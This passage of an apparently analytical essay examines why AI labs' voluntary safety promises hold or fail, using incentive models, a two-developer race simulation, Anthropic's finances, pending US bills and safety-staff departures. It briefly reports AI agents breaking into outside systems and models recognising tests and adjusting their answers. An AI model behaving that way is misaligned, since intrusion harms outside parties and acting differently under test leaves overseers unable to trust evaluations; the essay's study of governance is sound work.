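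AI labs' promises have mostly lacked this feature. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best counterexample, because the company acted on its own rule before it had proof of danger. But it did so a few weeks after its agents broke into another company, when ignoring the rule would have been unusually embarrassing.

These cases are well known, so we can't learn much about how often self-governance works by counting the successes. Suppose 100 groups of researchers promise to stop a dangerous experiment, and 30 keep their word. If historians write about ten of the successes and five of the failures, a reader will see a success rate of 67% instead of 30%. The bias could also make self-governance look less successful than it is, since a scandal attracts more attention than a promise that everyone keeps.

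The table cannot show what caused the outcomes, either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from oversight of software that advises judges on sentencing to the labs' voluntary commitments. Some of the weakest institutions govern the most capable systems. Rost cannot tell whether capable systems are harder to govern or the labs designed weak rules. Similarly, companies with a lot to gain from breaking a promise may write vaguer promises, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the wording.

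### When breaking a promise begins to pay

A simple model helps to explain how a sincere promise can fail. A lab has reason to keep its promise as long as

*g* < *pF* + *V*,

where *g* is what it would gain by breaking the promise, *p* is the chance that someone catches it, *F* is the penalty if they do, and *V* is the value of continued cooperation with other labs.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is zero and *pF* stays at 30, which could mean a 50% chance of a penalty of 60. The gain from breaking the promise starts at 10 and grows by 50% a year. The last two columns show what happens if cooperation is worth something.

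| Years since the promise | Gain, *g* | Limit if *V* = 0 | Limit if *V* stays at 20 | Limit if *V* starts at 20 and halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 3 | 33.75 | 30 | 50 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 30 | 50 | 31.25 |

Without cooperation, the promise fails in year three even though nobody's intentions have changed, so executives could have been sincere when they made it. Lasting cooperation worth 20 delays the failure by only one year, and cooperation that fades does not delay it.

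Larger penalties also delay the failure less than one might expect. Doubling *pF* to 60 postpones it from year three to year five. To remain effective, the penalty has to grow with the gain, as it would if a lab lost a share of its revenue or its right to sell a model. New York's fines are fixed, so they will matter less as the labs grow.

The model leaves out conscience. Some executives will keep a promise even when it loses the company money, and Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022 without having promised anything. But a company's leaders can change, and even conscientious ones may persuade themselves that an expensive promise no longer serves its purpose.

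### A race between two developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a more detailed model to examine whether it is better to penalise all unsafe developers or only those that promised to be safe. In the model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. A developer that wins after skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

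Suppose the prize is 100, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The model measures earnings per round, so finishing sooner counts as earning more. If we ignore the small costs and income along the way, two safe developers can expect 50 each, while two unsafe ones can expect only 37.5 each (50 × 1.5 × 50%). An unsafe developer racing a safe one can expect 75 and leaves its rival with almost nothing. Each developer is therefore tempted to skip precautions, although both would do better if neither did.

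For a speed advantage *s*, this conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 33% to 78% in this example. Above that range developers choose safety on their own, and below it both earn more by taking the risk.

Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Before each race, the two competing developers could promise to be safe, and the promise took effect only if both agreed. A developer that broke it lost speed, and if its rival imposed the penalty, the rival lost some speed too. A developer that made no promise could take risks without punishment.

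Between 33% and 78%, adding promises to punishment generally led to less unsafe behaviour than punishment alone, especially when punishment was expensive for the developer imposing it. Below 33%, cheap and effective penalties for everyone discouraged risks that would have benefited developers, whereas under voluntary promises, risk-takers could decline to sign. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalties. When punishment was weak, some developers made promises and broke them.

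At moderate risk, the most successful developers promised safety only to rivals that promised it in return, took risks against everyone else, and punished rivals that broke their promise. This strategy combines a competitor clause with a penalty. The labs' own competitor clauses let them relax their safeguards if a rival is careless, but don't let them punish a rival for breaking its word.

The results depend on the generous assumptions that the race is short, that there are only two developers, and that each can always see when the other cheats. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more developers, but leave studying promises among larger groups to future work.

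More seriously, a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. At a speed advantage of 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster therefore counts as acceptable in the model, because the developers gain on average. People outside the companies would strongly disagree if the disaster could kill them. The argument against penalising everyone is therefore weak for catastrophic risks, but the case for attaching a penalty to a promise is still good.

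### What makes promises harder to keep

Anthropic's flotation shows how quickly commercial stakes can rise. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on November 19, its first day of trading, and has since settled at around $1.3 trillion. Shareholders can now sell as soon as a delay worries them, which makes the financial cost of a delay more visible to executives and to staff who own shares.

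Anthropic also has large bills for compute. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue given in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts all of Anthropic's compute agreements at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. On either figure, Anthropic would have to keep paying for chips during a pause. It could use them for customers or safety research, but in a long pause it would be paying for capacity meant for growth it had postponed.

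Still, Anthropic can afford to keep an expensive promise, since Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand. He also notes that its founders will largely control it through a special share, so they could abandon a safety rule themselves, but outside shareholders could not easily force them to. Anthropic has delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else, so Mowshowitz goes a little too far when he concludes from the filing that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

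Warning investors about risks does not seem to restrain a company much. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One is that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. Investors bought the shares even though they could have read this warning.

New entrants make a pact less valuable to every lab that keeps it. If three labs each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a pact for a year, the chance that all three keep it is 73%. With ten labs, it is 35%. The true chance may well be lower, because when one lab breaks the pact, the others have a reason to follow.

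Vague wording makes breaches harder to detect because it is unclear what counts as one. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of meeting fixed safety levels, but concedes that they may disagree about what counts as good enough. Its reason for the change is fair, because nobody knows exactly which tests and safeguards future models will need. But other parts of the policy show that precision is sometimes possible. For example, one test for dangerously fast AI research is whether AI makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two.

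A company that can change its own rules may never have to break them. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, compared with four between September 2023 and May 2025. Frequent revision is not bad in itself. NIH also revised its guidelines on recombinant DNA, but it debated the changes in public, and the researchers who wanted looser rules did not make the final decision.

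Promises also weaken as people forget the accident that prompted them. The last column of the table above shows how labs could cooperate while the danger is fresh, then gradually lose interest as the gain from cheating grows. INPO has tried to prevent this by making every plant act on the lessons of Davis-Besse. AI labs may have more trouble remembering past incidents, because a team that joins in 2028 will be using very different models and may dismiss the incidents of 2026 as problems of an earlier generation.

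### Who can make a breach more expensive

Funders had great influence over biologists, who needed a new grant every few years. Anthropic's investors have much less influence because the company already has most of the money it raised, and many of them want faster growth. Large customers may be better placed to demand safety. The New Republic reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If they required outside certification, Anthropic would take the demand seriously, just as chemical distributors accepted inspections because manufacturers insisted. But SpaceX owns a competing lab, so its demands could serve its own interests as well as safety.

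Insurers could charge careless labs more or refuse to cover them. This works best when accidents are common enough for an insurer to estimate their cost, as with small data breaches. Nobody has good figures for the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay. Nuclear insurers reinforced INPO's ratings, but they insured plants with decades of operating records, and INPO's inspectors told them which plants were badly run.

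Labs share a reputation to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems, and public concern quickly spread to the whole industry. But labs also compete for customers and recruits by claiming to be safer than one another. Electric utilities rarely had rivals, so they had little to gain from another utility's accident. An AI lab, however, might win business from a competitor's failure if the public blamed only that competitor.

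The threat of a law deters a lab from breaking a promise only to the extent that a breach would make the law more likely. Suppose a lab expects a strict law to cost it 100, and breaking a promise would raise the chance of that law from 20% to 50%. The expected cost of the breach is then 30, the same as *pF* in the earlier example. If Congress seemed certain to act, or certain not to, keeping the promise would not change the lab's chance of facing the law. The law would also cost other labs money, so each has a reason to discipline the lab most likely to provoke it.

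Three federal proposals were pending in December 2026, as Hashim and colleagues describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what they would ask of labs:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
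- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would change a lab's incentives most directly. Han and colleagues observe that a vaccine developer earns its prize only after regulators approve the vaccine, while an AI developer can usually deploy its product immediately. Approval before release would let a regulator withhold some of the reward until a lab showed that its model was safe, but would not by itself stop the lab from using the model internally.

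All three, though, are weaker threats than the electricity tax that helped create EPRI. The utilities had a year to avoid that tax, whereas the labs face no deadline and President Trump has resisted new safety rules. Amodei has also asked for several of the measures in these bills, and a company that wants a law has little reason to fear it. The threat probably matters more to companies that dislike regulation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for instance, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" but said that unsafe labs should shut down, and pointed to the civil and criminal penalties they might face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

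### Staff as enforcers

Employees are well placed to notice a broken promise, and in autumn 2026 several publicly pressured their companies.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

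Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He was warning about the direction of the industry and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule.

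Coxon's warning seems to have had some effect. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that Amodei and Altman endorsed slowing frontier research after Coxon resigned. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him a few days earlier, and he helped bring its evidence to a much larger audience.

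David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI drew less attention, but he knew the company's rules better. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI relied too much on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared. He wanted labs to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against ordinary human error. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had not knowingly met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

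OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when necessary, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It has done so, but mostly after something had gone wrong, which was Robinson's complaint. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Even a framework that requires the right safeguards can fail if the people applying it are rushing from one launch to the next.

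Coxon and Robinson chose to leave, but OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models. OpenAI's investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI had not approved the messaging app, but says this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

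The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* that the company blamed his communication with METR without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year before, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

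Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and an employer may have good legal reasons to keep evidence about individuals private. But all three researchers had campaigned for outside scrutiny or a slower pace, and their dismissal could frighten colleagues even if it was justified. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

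The researchers asked OpenAI to write clear rules for contact with outside safety organisations, keep its promise to bring in auditors, and preserve its ability to monitor how models reason. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, although the researchers had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside assessment altogether. Clear rules on what employees may tell those assessors would reassure employees more than another statement that OpenAI welcomes disagreement.

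Staff are therefore useful but unreliable enforcers. A resignation can embarrass a lab, but the person who left can no longer see what it is doing, and those who remain may be less inclined to object. Unvested shares give employees good reason to keep quiet, though those who have already sold enough shares can more easily afford to leave.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many companies build AI products, but only a few can train frontier models, partly because the chips cost so much. The number of AI developers is therefore less of an obstacle than it might seem. But one refusal ended the 1939 plan, even though there were fewer physics laboratories to persuade than there are companies with AI safety policies today. A pact among three or four AI labs could fail in the same way if one of them expected to take the others' customers.

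Secrecy is a greater problem. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause would have had to publish to gain from it, whereas an AI lab can keep a discovery secret for months and still profit by using it to improve a product. AI models are also harder to inspect than the weakened bacteria discussed at Asilomar, which did not grow differently when tested. Coxon says models now routinely recognise tests and take this into account in their responses, and Rost argues that access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem.

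State rivalry has sometimes helped self-governance. American physicists accepted secrecy in 1940 partly because they did not want to help Germany, and withholding a result did their own country very little harm. Rivalry with China could similarly persuade AI labs to guard their weights more closely. But it also makes a pause harder to accept, because stopping work might give China time to catch up. That danger constrains any agreement that includes only American companies, although labs can exaggerate it. Coxon considers some of the industry's fear of China excessive and thinks companies can use it to justify pressing ahead.

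The difference in profits limits the comparison more than the number of developers does. The biologists of 1974 were not in a commercial race, whereas Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The nuclear and chemical industries are closer comparisons than Asilomar because they also had large revenues when they adopted their codes. But utilities could usually pass costs on to customers who had no other supplier, and chemical companies did not expect one company among them to win most of the market.

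AI also differs from recombinant DNA research in that its dangers are growing. As biologists learned more, they found less to fear and relaxed their rules, so their promises became easier to keep. AI models are becoming more capable and harder to monitor, so a lab will probably have to accept longer delays and more expensive safeguards to keep its promises, just as its competitors give it more reasons to break them.
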